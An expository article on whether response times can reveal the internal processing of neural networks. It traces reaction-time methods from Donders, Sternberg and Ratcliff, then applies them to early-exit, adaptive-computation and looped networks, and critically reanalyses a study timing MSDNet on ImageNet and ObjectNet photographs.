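# Response times as evidence about how deep neural networks decide: what the method requires and where it fails

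## How reaction times became evidence about hidden mental steps

Response-time analysis of neural networks means inferring how a network reached a decision from how long it took to answer. Psychologists have done this with people for more than 150 years. They measure a person's reaction time, the interval between the appearance of a stimulus and the response, then change the task slightly and use the change in reaction time to infer mental steps they cannot observe. The research on networks is recent and there is little of it. It concerns networks that spend more computation on some inputs than on others, so that their response time, the interval between receiving an input and giving an answer, varies. Whether this variation reveals anything about a network's internal steps depends on assumptions that psychologists have long debated in the human case.

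### Layers, confidence and the black box

A deep neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. An image classifier, for example, receives a picture as a grid of numbers. The first layer multiplies and adds those numbers using stored values called weights, then passes the results to the second layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on to the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. A "feature" is a pattern in the input that some part of a layer responds to. In image classifiers, early layers tend to respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into complex ones such as wheels or faces.

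The last layer produces one score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z_i is the score of class i, its softmax value is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 2 for leopard, 1 for jaguar and 0 for house cat. The softmax values are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of them, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. Had the leopard score been 4, the confidence would have been 0.94. Confidence in this sense is only a number that the classifier computes, and a classifier can be highly confident and wrong.

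All of this arithmetic can in principle be inspected, but it explains little. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, point out that reading every parameter of some practical image classifiers would take a person more than 50 years. They divide the black-box problem into two obstacles. Companies keep many models proprietary, so outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. Even researchers with full access to the weights may be unable to explain how the weights combine to produce a decision. Taylor and Taylor's proposal starts from the observation that psychologists have always worked under similar conditions.

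### Donders and the subtraction method

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, physiologists thought nerve signals travelled too fast to measure. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured their speed by stimulating a frog's nerve at two points, one close to the muscle and one further away. He took the difference between the two delays before the muscle contracted as the time the signal took to travel between the points. This gave a speed of about 100 feet per second.

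The Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders wanted to measure how long thought takes. The time of a simple reaction could not isolate this, because he counted twelve events between a stimulus and a person's signal in reply, from the effect on the sense organ to the movement of the muscle. After allowing for the time taken by the nerves, he could conclude that the mental part took less than a tenth of a second, but he could not set a lower limit. His solution, described in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868, "The Speed of Mental Processes"), was to add a mental act to the task and measure how much longer the response took.

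In one of Donders's experiments, two people sat before a device that traced sound on a turning cylinder, alongside the vibrations of a tuning fork that served as a clock. One person called out a vowel and the other repeated it as fast as possible. When Donders knew in advance which vowel was coming, he needed 0.201 seconds on average. When it could be any of five, he needed 0.284 seconds. The difference, 0.083 seconds, was his estimate of the time it takes to recognise a vowel and settle on the matching response. With only two possible vowels, the difference fell to 0.056 seconds. The estimate also depended on the statistic used, since the series that gave 0.083 seconds from the averages gave 0.067 seconds from the fastest responses.

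The subtraction is valid only if everything else in the two tasks takes equally long, and Donders assumed that it did. Yet he criticized Helmholtz for a similar assumption. Helmholtz had tried to time human sensory nerves by stimulating the skin at two distances from the brain, and Donders objected that this method assumed the brain's part took equally long whichever spot received the stimulus. He compared this to someone who enters a room by one of two doors, on a different errand each time, and leaves by a third; the two stays are unlikely to be equally long. A similar objection applies to the vowel task. A person who knows that "ee" is coming can shape the mouth for it beforehand, so the easier task may both omit the recognition step and shorten the speaking. The 83 milliseconds would then be the sum of the two reductions.

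Later psychologists used the name "pure insertion" for the assumption that one can add or remove a mental step without changing the others. Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, reviews two experiments that tested it by having people classify letters. Some people pressed a different button for each class, while others responded to only one class, which removed the step of choosing a response. In the first experiment, by Egeth and Blecker, the people with one response were faster and the pattern of results was otherwise much the same, as pure insertion requires. In the second, by Egeth, Marcus and Bevan, the two patterns were very different, so removing the choice had changed the rest of the processing. Nobody could have known beforehand whether the assumption would hold in either experiment.

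One partial safeguard is to insert the same step several times. If a person must compare a digit with every item on a memorised list, and each comparison is a separate step, pure insertion predicts that each extra item adds the same amount of time. Lists of two, three and four items might then take 440, 480 and 520 milliseconds, whereas increments of 40 and then 90 milliseconds would count against pure insertion. This safeguard does not address Pachella's second complaint, which is that to build the comparison task, the experimenter must already know which steps the task contains, when those steps are usually what is in dispute.

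### Sternberg's additive factors

In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the psychologist Saul Sternberg offered a way to find the steps, called the additive-factors method. The experimenter keeps all the steps of one task and varies two or more factors within it, such as how clearly a digit appears on the screen and how many digits the person has memorised. The method assumes that the task consists of successive stages, that total time is the sum of their durations, and that each stage produces the same kind of result however long it takes. If two factors affect different stages, their effects on average reaction time should then add. If the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other, both affect at least one of the same stages.

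With invented figures, in milliseconds:

| | Two digits memorised | Four digits memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 | 480 |
| Degraded digit | 450 | 530 |

Degrading the digit adds 50 milliseconds to the response time, and lengthening the list adds 80. Doing both adds 130, as we would expect if degrading the digit slows reading it and lengthening the list slows the memory search. If the bottom right-hand figure had been 590 milliseconds, the extra 60 would have suggested that both factors affect the same stage.

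Sternberg applied this to the memorised-list task, using four factors. Pachella reports that five of the six pairs of factors had additive effects. Sternberg had not tested the sixth pair directly, but argued on other grounds that its effects were additive too. He concluded that the task had four stages: encoding the digit, comparing it with the list, choosing a response and carrying it out.

Pachella thought the method useful but warned against holding "with any tenacity" to a model that had nothing else in its favour. The pattern of times does not identify the stages or their order. The experimenter infers both by judging what each factor is likely to affect. Claiming additivity also means claiming that the factors do not interact, and few reaction-time experiments are precise enough to establish that. The method also depends on the mean of a sum of durations being the sum of their means,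 which is not generally true of medians, so an experimenter who reports medians cannot rely on it. Much later, Sternberg (2013) himself wrote in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that additivity raises one's belief in separate stages, each affected by its own factor, but does not imply them, because models without successive stages can also produce it.

### Slow answers without an additional step

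The subtraction and additive-factors methods both attribute a longer reaction time to a stage that one condition adds or prolongs. In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, Ratcliff (1978) instead proposed a single process that runs until it has enough evidence. For example, a person sees a test word and must say whether it was on a memorised list. In the simplest version of the theory, the person compares the features of the test word with those of a remembered word one by one, adding one to a count for each match and subtracting one for each mismatch. The comparison ends in a match if the count reaches an upper boundary, and in a non-match if it reaches a lower one.

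Suppose the count starts at 5, with boundaries at 10 and 0. Let p be the chance that any one feature matches, q = 1 − p the chance that it does not, and k = 5 the distance from the start to either boundary. The standard results for a random walk between two boundaries are

chance of ending at the upper boundary: P = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^k)

average number of comparisons: k(2P − 1) / (p − q)

If nine features in ten match, the count reaches the upper boundary after about 6 comparisons and almost never ends at the wrong one. If six in ten match, it takes about 19 comparisons and ends at the wrong boundary 12 times in 100. At 20 milliseconds a comparison, the weak match takes about 260 milliseconds longer than the strong one. An experimenter who applied Donders's subtraction to those times would wrongly infer a hidden mental act lasting a quarter of a second. The person performs the same operation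 in both cases but repeats it more often when the evidence is weaker.

Ratcliff's full model replaces the counting with a continuous process called diffusion. The drift rate is the average amount of evidence that accumulates per unit of time. *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) describes the response time as the time the process needs to reach a boundary plus a constant for taking in the stimulus and making the response. Ratcliff wanted to explain, among other findings, an experiment by Juola and colleagues in which people took about 120 milliseconds longer to reject a word that sounded like one on their list than to reject an unrelated word. On his account, evidence against the sound-alike builds up more slowly, so the delay doesn't require an additional check of the spelling. The theory also predicts that as the match weakens, the fastest responses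 slow a little and the slowest slow a great deal, which stretches the tail of the distribution. However, quite different mechanisms can sometimes produce the same distribution.

Reaction time depends on the boundaries as well as the evidence. If the person with the weak match is more cautious and moves both boundaries to a distance of 10 from the start, the average rises from 19 comparisons to about 48, and errors fall from 12 per cent to under 2. So a change in caution can look like a change in difficulty. Five years earlier, Pachella had noted that people in these experiments usually make two or three per cent errors, and that in this range a small difference in error rate can go with a large difference in time. Comparisons of reaction times are therefore hard to interpret without the error rates.

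### Why researchers wanted the same tool for networks

Taylor and Taylor begin their case for experiments on networks by criticising the usual ways of explaining them. Many of these methods produce a picture after the network has answered and leave a person to interpret it. LIME, a widely used method, marks the parts of an image that count most towards a given answer. Taylor and Taylor applied it to a classifier's responses to a pug wrapped in a blanket. The classifier's first choice was "bath towel" and its fourth was "three-toed sloth", and LIME marked the same parts of the image for both. This gives some reason to doubt that the marks explain the "bath towel" answer, even if they look convincing.

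They recommend that researchers commit to a hypothesis first, then build inputs that could prove it wrong. One of their examples is an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who made images with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the images by shape, while the networks tended to rely on the surface. The comparison needed only well-chosen images and the answers to them, not access to the networks' weights.

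An answer alone shows which cue determined it but very little about how much processing came before it. Response time might supply that information. For psychologists it was close to a last resort because, as Pachella observes, duration is the only property of a mental event that one can study directly in an intact person while the event takes place. Researchers who have a network's weights can record every layer's activity, which is much more informative than timing, so the method is most useful to people without that access. But with an open network, an experimenter can also draw a conclusion from timing alone and then look inside to see whether it was right, which Donders could not do for his estimate of 83 milliseconds.

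Response times can serve as evidence about hidden mental steps only if they vary and processing time is meaningfully connected to performance. Shekhar gives these two conditions in *Artificial Cognition*, a set of 2020 slides that come almost entirely from Eric Taylor.

An ordinary classifier does not meet the condition that response times vary, because it runs every layer for every image. An early-exit network can meet it, because it has additional classifiers at several depths and stops at the first one whose confidence reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the photograph that scored 0.67 for leopard would go on to further layers, and the one that scored 0.94 would exit immediately. The response time must also depend on the work that the decision required, since a server that pauses at random produces varied times that have nothing to do with the image.

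### From a difference in time to a claim about features

Where both conditions hold, the argument from timing has four steps.

1. The experimenter prepares two sets of inputs that differ in one controlled respect, for example whether an object fits the scene around it.
2. Because of that difference, the network computes more layers on average for one set before it answers. Its processing depth is greater.
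3. The additional layers lengthen the response time by an amount that the experimenter can measure.
4. From the longer time the experimenter concludes that the slower set required features that only the later layers provide.

An outside observer controls the network's inputs and measures its response times. The observer infers depth, then uses it to infer features, so an error about depth also undermines the conclusion about features.

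Even when times are measured perfectly, their averages don't show how the extra time is spread across images. Suppose each block of layers takes 4 milliseconds, and one set of images averages 10 milliseconds and the other 12. The difference is half a block, but no image can use half a block. Half of the images in the slower set may have gone one block further, or one in eight may have gone four blocks further while the rest took no extra time. Both patterns produce the same averages, but the first suggests a mild difficulty that many images share, and the second suggests a few very hard images.

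The conclusion about features requires more assumptions than the others. Taylor and Taylor reasoned that an early-exit network should respond faster to images that it can classify with features from its earlier layers, and they report supporting results from an image classifier called MSDNet. This prediction assumes that features become more complex with depth. Shekhar acknowledges in the slides that the correlation is imperfect, because the architecture lets layers share features, so a late classifier may be using simple features from an early layer. Ratcliff's account suggests that confidence could also rise slowly towards the threshold because each block adds a little more evidence of the same simple kind. The network would then answer late without having used any complex features.

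## Why some networks take longer on some inputs

An ordinary image classifier runs all its layers for every picture, so the amount of arithmetic is always the same. ResNet-101, a widely used classifier with 101 layers, needs about 15.6 billion arithmetic operations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, according to *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016). A photograph of a blank wall takes as many operations as a photograph of a crowded street. Measured times still differ slightly from run to run, but the differences come from the machine and carry almost no information about the picture. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference* (Bolukbasi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats the full network's prediction time as a constant.

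Networks that read text take longer on longer texts, even when the problem is no harder. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) point out in *PonderNet* that a standard network's computation grows with the size of the input, not with the complexity of the problem. Dividing two numbers is harder than adding them, but if the two questions are equally long, a standard network does the same work to produce the first piece of its answer.

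*Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls a network static if its sequence of computations is fixed after training, and dynamic if the sequence can change with the input. Some dynamic networks don't have informative response times, because the time generally varies with the input only if the number of layers or repeated steps does. In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models, only some of the units in a layer are active for a given input. *ERDE* (2025) classes this as dynamic width because every layer still runs, so two inputs can take quite different routes in the same time.

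### Early exits

The simplest way to vary the depth is to attach exit classifiers to a network at several points. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, set out the procedure for one input, which in outline is:

1. Run the input through the next block of layers.
2. Pass the result to the exit classifier at that depth and read its confidence.
3. Compare the confidence with the exit threshold.
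4. If the confidence is high enough, return that classifier's preferred answer and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

At the last exit the network answers whatever its confidence.

BranchyNet measures confidence by entropy, which depends on all the softmax values, not just the largest. Entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, and it is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The leopard photograph from the softmax example has an entropy of 0.83 when the leopard score is 2 and 0.27 when it is 4, so with an entropy threshold of 0.5, the network would stop only with the higher score.

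Teerapittayanon and colleagues added exits to three existing classifiers. LeNet sorted handwritten digits, and AlexNet and a 110-layer ResNet sorted small photographs into ten classes. On an ordinary processor the results were:

| Network | Left at exit 1 | Left at exit 2 | Left at exit 3 | Average time before | Average time with exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 94.3% | 5.6% | none | 3.37 ms | 0.62 ms |
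| AlexNet | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.2% | 9.56 ms | 6.32 ms |
| ResNet | 41.5% | 13.8% | 44.7% | 137.2 ms | 73.5 ms |

The last exit in each row is the end of the original network. Most ResNet images either left at the first exit, which branches off after the second layer, or went through the whole network. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points for ResNet and rose slightly for the other two networks.

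These percentages depend on the thresholds the experimenters chose, and other thresholds would have sent different proportions of the same images to each exit. The experimenters tried many combinations, plotted accuracy against time, and picked a point where the network was much faster and about as accurate as before.

Exit classifiers also add computation, so an image that passes through all of them to the end of the network takes longer than it would have in the original network. The extra computation can be small. In *DistrEE* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), six extra exits added 0.88 per cent to the computation of a small image classifier. Accuracy rose from 47 per cent at the first exit to 91 per cent at the last.

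Designers have tried several stopping rules besides entropy. Some compare the largest softmax value with a threshold, the rule used in the examples here. Others train a separate function to assess whether the current answer is good enough. Peng and colleagues could not use softmax confidence because their system splits the work across several devices, none of which has the whole answer. Their network instead stops when the features at an exit differ enough from those at the first exit.

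Most early-exit networks are trained without the rule that decides when to exit. *Conditional computation in neural networks*, a 2024 overview, notes that all the exits run during training, and that the amount of computation varies between inputs only when someone applies an "external heuristic" afterwards. Two people can therefore run identical weights with different rules and get different response times.

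### How a threshold can reverse the order

Suppose a network has five exits, and two images produce these confidences:

| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Image D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.6, image C stops at exit 1 and image D at exit 3. If each block takes 4 milliseconds and the classifiers take no time, C takes 4 milliseconds and D takes 12. An experimenter would conclude that D was harder. With a threshold of 0.9, D still stops at exit 3, but C continues to exit 5 and takes 20 milliseconds, so C looks harder. At 0.7 they tie at exit 3. At 0.95 they tie at exit 5, where D has to stop although its confidence is only 0.94.

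The weights, the images and all ten confidences are the same throughout, so a response time depends on the stopping rule as well as the network. The claim that an image "needs more processing" is therefore incomplete without the stopping rule used.

This is worse than the problem of caution in human experiments. In Ratcliff's counting model, the same added caution lengthens all reaction times, but the weaker match is still slower on average. Here the order changes because the two rows of confidences cross. C's confidence is higher at exits 1, 2 and 5, and D's is higher at exits 3 and 4. If C's confidence had been at least as high as D's at every exit, C would not have stopped later than D at any threshold.

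An experimenter who controls the early-exit threshold can repeat the comparison at several settings. If one set of images is slower at all of them, the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. Someone who can only send inputs to another company's server can't do this, and might not know if the operator changed the threshold between two sessions. Operators have a reason to change it. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that setting the threshold separately for each use of a language model, such as customer support or programming, raised the share of early exits by up to 59 percentage points.

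### Exits added after training

Exits can be added to a network after it has been trained. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains only the exit classifiers. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, two pretrained image classifiers. They also trained a decision function for each possible exit, which weighs the time saved by stopping against the risk of a worse answer. The functions that worked best used confidence measures such as entropy as input. The networks processed the average image 20 to 30 per cent faster, with a modest loss of accuracy.

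A network's response times can change from constant to variable without any change to its weights. Setting the thresholds so high that no input can exit early restores the original answers at a nearly constant time. Someone who knows only which model a company runs therefore cannot tell whether its response times carry information.

### Networks that learn when to stop

In a recurrent network the same layers run repeatedly and update a stored state, so the number of steps is easy to vary. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, made that number something the network learns. The method, known as ACT, adds one unit that reads the state after each step n and produces a halting score h_n between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step at which the scores add up to almost 1:

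N = the smallest n for which h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n ≥ 1 − ε

Graves set ε to 0.01, so that a single very high score can stop the network after one step. If the scores are 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50, their running totals are 0.10, 0.35, 0.75 and 1.25, and the network stops after step 4.

The network then outputs a weighted average of the results from all four steps. The weights for the first three steps are their halting scores, and the fourth step gets the remainder, 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The fourth step therefore contributes less than the third, so an ACT network that stops late has not necessarily found its answer late.

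Without a penalty on computing time, the network would learn to compute for as long as possible. Graves therefore added τ × (N + R) to the training error, where R is the remaining weight (0.25 in the example) and τ sets the size of the penalty. The results were quite sensitive to τ. One of his tasks was parity, in which the network receives up to 64 values of 1 or −1 and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. When τ was moderate, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of values. When τ was high, the number of steps stayed about the same for every input and errors rose sharply on the longer ones, so the difficulty of the inputs affected the error rate but not the time.

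Graves found that when the penalty for extra steps was low, networks trained in the same way could solve the task correctly but differ widely in how many steps they took. Harder inputs within a task did not always take more steps, either. When the task was to work out a chain of logical operations, some networks took more than ten steps on a single operation, the easiest case, although the number of steps rose gradually from five operations upwards, as expected. Someone who timed one of these networks could therefore have ranked easy chains as harder than moderate ones.

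PonderNet, which Banino and colleagues developed at DeepMind, changes what the halting score means. At step n the network produces λ_n, the probability of stopping now given that it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is then

p_n = λ_n × (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_(n−1))

At each step, PonderNet computes λ, the chance of stopping there if it hasn't already stopped. If λ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 at the first three steps, the chances of stopping at those steps are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.36, and the chance of stopping later is 0.09. The network draws the stopping step at random from these chances and returns only that step's answer, so the same input can take one step on one run and three on the next. An experimenter therefore has to run each input many times and compare the average number of steps. This isn't necessary with an adaptive computation time (ACT)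 network, which always takes the same number of steps on the same input.

PonderNet's training error includes a term that pulls the stopping probabilities towards a distribution the designer chooses. This pull was fairly weak on parity, where a network with a preset average of 10 steps settled at about 3. Banino and colleagues also trained a network on inputs with up to 48 values and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96. It took about 5 steps on the longer inputs, almost twice as many as on the lengths it was trained on, and was nearly always right, whereas ACT did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that computation can increase with difficulty, though the task was artificial and the experimenters knew exactly how difficult each input was.

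### Which of these designs language models use

Looped language models have revived the recurrent idea. They pass each token, a word or piece of a word, through the same block of layers several times. In Ouro, a family of looped models released in 2025, the block has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026). After each pass, a halting gate gives the probability that each token should stop. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a similar model with a 24-layer block that runs up to four times, and *CHASE* (2026) adds exit gates to smaller looped models. Another looped model, by Geiping and colleagues, needs no trained gate and stops processing a token when its predictions hardly change from one pass to the next. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) instead uses a small separate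 controller to set how long a language model keeps refining its internal state.

A looped model takes longer when it makes more passes through the same layers, and the number of passes again depends on the threshold. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, a 2026 paper, used arithmetic word problems to test gates on Ouro and Huginn, the model by Geiping and colleagues. Changing the threshold changed the average number of passes, and performance held up down to an average of about 2.5 passes for Ouro and 8 for Huginn.

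A halting gate does not guarantee early stopping. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a token whose stopping probabilities imply an average of 3.7 passes out of a possible 8. The usual rule stops a token once its accumulated stopping probability reaches 90 per cent. This token has 18 per cent of its probability on the last pass, so its total is only 82 per cent after seven passes and it runs all eight. The models that Wu and colleagues trained behaved similarly. In one with 370 million parameters, the gate predicted an average of 3.74 passes, but tokens ran for an average of 7.76. Such a model's response times would be almost as uninformative as a standard network's, even though its gate produces different probabilities for different tokens.

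The cause was that training scored a blend of all the passes and never the single pass at which a token stops. Wu and colleagues scored every pass separately, added strong pressure to stop early, and lowered the limit from 90 to 30 per cent. The average then fell to 2.83 passes. But when the model processed 32 sequences together, the average rose to 4.40 because each batch had to wait for its slowest token, which means that a token's time in a batch depends partly on unrelated texts.

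Most large language models are not looped, and *River-LLM* (2026) describes early exits in them as largely confined to academic research so far. One obstacle it describes is that each layer uses information it stored about earlier tokens. If a token exits at layer 10, layers 11 and beyond store nothing for it, and that information is missing when a later token reaches them. Some systems work around this. *TIDE* (2026) adds exits to trained models with 8 billion parameters and reports that 99 per cent of generated tokens took an early exit. Throughput rose by at most 8.1 per cent, so even a high exit rate may save little time.

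Newer models also seem to leave less room for early exits. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the best case for six models not specially trained for early exits. They stopped processing a token at a layer whose output was close enough to the final layer's, a comparison a working system could make only by running the final layer. They then found the largest share of layers that tokens could skip without accuracy falling by more than about 5 percentage points. On a test of general knowledge, the share was 4.7 per cent for Llama 2, from 2023, and 0.2 and 0.3 per cent for two of its successors. The highest figure was 7.3 per cent, for an open model from OpenAI.

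In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could stop halfway through the network for 96 per cent of tokens on arithmetic word problems, but for only 8 per cent on explanations in Chinese. Both figures require the early exits to match the full model's output to the same degree. Much of this apparent room for stopping early disappears when the final answers have to be correct. Three models that had each solved sixty arithmetic problems when run in full solved only 10 to 28 of them with early exits.

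The two papers also differ on how much depth depends on the text. Wei and colleagues found that the pattern across layers depended mostly on the model and only weakly on the task, whereas the gap between 96 and 8 per cent suggests a strong effect. But the papers measured different things, and a slight shift in average similarity could move many tokens across a threshold. If Wei and colleagues are right about large models in general, timing would reveal little about an input, even in models with exits.

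For now, someone who times a commercial language model has no good reason to assume that its depth varies. A longer wait more likely means that the model generated more tokens, including reasoning tokens.

### Computation time as a clue to structure

Graves was among the first to treat a network's computation time as information about its input. He trained adaptive computation time (ACT) networks to read Wikipedia text one character at a time and predict the next character. The networks took more steps at the spaces between words, and still more at commas and full stops. He suggested that they used the extra steps to predict the next word or clause, and compared this with self-paced reading experiments, in which people also slow down at such boundaries.

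A second passage contained unpredictable ID numbers. The network's error and uncertainty were high there, but it did not take more steps. Graves thought this unsurprising, since more computation cannot improve a prediction about random digits. He hoped computation time might separate structure from noise better than measures of uncertainty do.

An early-exit network with a confidence threshold should do the opposite, because its confidence would stay low on random digits and it would run to the last layer on every one. A long response time might then mean that the input was impossible to predict, while in Graves's network it suggested that further computation was worth the time penalty. His account of what the extra steps were for remains a guess, since the passages he shows came from a single network with one time penalty, and ACT hardly changed the error rate on this task.

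Figurnov and colleagues applied ACT to ResNet-101 and let computation stop separately at each position in an image. This gave them a map of where the network had computed most. In photographs with a clear object, the extra computation tended to fall on the object rather than the background. They then compared the maps with other researchers' recordings of where 24 people looked in a set of 4,000 images. The networks had not been trained on eye movements.

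Figurnov and colleagues report that their maps match human fixations surprisingly well, but the maps improved only slightly on a very simple guess. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so using the same central blob for every image already scored 83.4 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers blurred their maps and added a central blob, the combinations scored 84.6 and 84.7, so the maps themselves contributed little more than one point.

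Both studies counted steps inside the network. An outside observer could have measured only the total time for each image, and in one of Figurnov and colleagues' networks the amount of arithmetic per image typically differed from the average by only about 4 per cent.

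## What the first experiments on an image classifier found

Graves and Figurnov counted steps inside their networks, while Taylor, Shekhar and Taylor (2020), in *Response Time Analysis for Explainability of Visual Processing in CNNs*, timed responses with a clock. They ran two experiments on MSDNet, an early-exit image classifier. One compared ordinary photographs with deliberately unusual ones, and the other compared photographs of rooms containing an object that belonged there with photographs of rooms containing one that didn't.

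### The network and its five exits

*Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang et al., 2017) presents MSDNet, a network designed to classify a whole batch of images with a fixed amount of computation. Images classified at an early exit leave more computation for the others. In one comparison, MSDNet matched the accuracy of a 110-layer ResNet using a tenth of the computation. Its layers represent each image at several resolutions, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the coarse features are important for accuracy at the early exits.

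Taylor and colleagues used a version with 38 layers and four resolutions. It had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. It has five exit classifiers:

| Exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer | 10 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 38 |
| Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 92.3% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers. The first exit's top-5 accuracy is 87.8 per cent, and the 28 layers after it add only 4.5 percentage points. If 40 per cent of the images went beyond layer 10 at some threshold, the first exit would already have had the correct label among its top five answers for at least two thirds of them.

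The experimenters gave the network one image at a time and timed each response with the computer's system clock. Because the times depend on the hardware, they drew conclusions only from differences in response time between images, networks or training methods.

Taylor and Taylor also report that their program saved the time, the classes and the confidence at every exit. This let them use 100 confidence thresholds between 0 and 1 instead of committing to one. For each threshold, they looked up how soon the network could have answered with at least that confidence. Each image's response time therefore rises in steps as the threshold rises, from the time of exit 1 to the times of later exits. It seems that the network did not have to stop early during the experiment, since the experimenters could work out afterwards where it would have stopped.

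### What an average over all thresholds measures

To compare sets of images, Taylor and colleagues averaged the response times over the whole range of thresholds. This average has a simple form. Let t_k be the time at exit k, and let M_k be the highest confidence at any exit up to and including k. The network continues past exit k only when the threshold is above M_k, which is true for a share 1 − M_k of the thresholds. If the last exit answers whatever its confidence, then

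mean response time = t_1 + (t_2 − t_1)(1 − M_1) + (t_3 − t_2)(1 − M_2) + (t_4 − t_3)(1 − M_3) + (t_5 − t_4)(1 − M_4)

The time between one exit and the next is nearly the same for every image, because every image that continues to the next exit passes through the same layers. Images differ in the network's confidence at the first four exits. The mean response time is therefore a weighted sum of those confidences, converted into milliseconds. Ranking the images from the confidences alone would give almost the same order as ranking them by response time.

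The average hides the fact that the order of images C and D in the earlier example depended on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, one takes three times as long as the other, but their means make them look almost equally hard. With 4 milliseconds per block, the means are 9.2 and 9.0 milliseconds, although neither image takes 9 milliseconds at any threshold.

In practice, the operator of an early-exit network sets particular thresholds, usually to fit a computing budget. *Resolution Adaptive Networks for Efficient Inference* (2020) describes a series of thresholds for different budgets. *Glance and Focus Networks for Dynamic Visual Recognition* (2022) follows MSDNet in estimating the thresholds on 50,000 images held out from training. A sweep from 0 to 1 gives every threshold equal weight, including thresholds so low that the network would accept almost any answer.

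The sweep avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold. But reducing each of the two curves to its mean discards any evidence that one set of images is slower at every threshold.

### Ordinary and unusual photographs

ImageNet often shows objects against typical backgrounds and from a few usual angles. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, collected 50,000 test photographs without these regularities. They asked people to photograph objects in their homes, with random instructions on how to turn each object, where to put it and what angle to photograph it from. Classifiers trained on ImageNet performed 40 to 45 per cent worse on these pictures.

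Taylor and colleagues compared MSDNet's response times to ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures, using the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that also occur in ImageNet. Their results cover only images for which MSDNet's last classifier ranked the correct label among its top five. Averaged over all thresholds, the response time was 27.40 milliseconds for ImageNet and 39.77 milliseconds for ObjectNet, 45 per cent longer. They inferred that ObjectNet's unusual photographs required higher-order features.

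They compared the two sets with a t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. They reported t = 9.29 and p < .001 but not the degrees of freedom, which would have shown how many values went into the test. They say they aggregated the times across all images at every level of confidence and ran the test on "these values". This suggests that each value was the mean for one threshold, giving 100 values per set.

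The reported figures fit that reading. A difference of 12.37 milliseconds and a t of 9.29 imply a standard error of 1.33 milliseconds. The standard deviation would then be about 9 milliseconds if each set held 100 values, which is plausible, but about 67 milliseconds if each set held 5,000 images. That is more than twice the ImageNet mean, and a network with only five exits could hardly produce so much variation.

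If the values were thresholds, the p-value means very little, because the experimenters chose how many thresholds to use and the same images contribute to the mean at each one. With the same network and photographs, t would have been about 29 if they had used 1,000 thresholds instead of 100, and about 3 if they had used 10. A better test would calculate one response time per image and compare each class in ImageNet with the same class in ObjectNet.

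A difference would probably still appear, because a gap of 12 milliseconds is large and fits independent evidence that ObjectNet is difficult for classifiers. The cause of the difference is less certain.

Rotation, background and viewpoint vary at once in ObjectNet, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. ObjectNet's photographs also come from a different source than those in ImageNet, on which MSDNet was trained. The ImageNet test pictures resemble the training pictures in many ways unrelated to the complexity of the pictures' features. Barbu and colleagues describe ObjectNet as easier than ImageNet in one respect, because its objects are mostly centred and unobstructed. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) adds that ObjectNet is also biased, since it consists of movable indoor objects of moderate size.

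Nobody measured how complex the features in either set were. Taylor and colleagues describe ObjectNet's features as "presumably complex", but the slower responses cannot confirm this if only the theory being tested links slowness to complexity. Unfamiliarity alone could slow responses by lowering the confidence at every exit. Taylor and colleagues propose separating the effects of rotation, background and viewpoint in later experiments. This should be possible because Barbu and colleagues recorded all three for every photograph, although those labels were not yet public.

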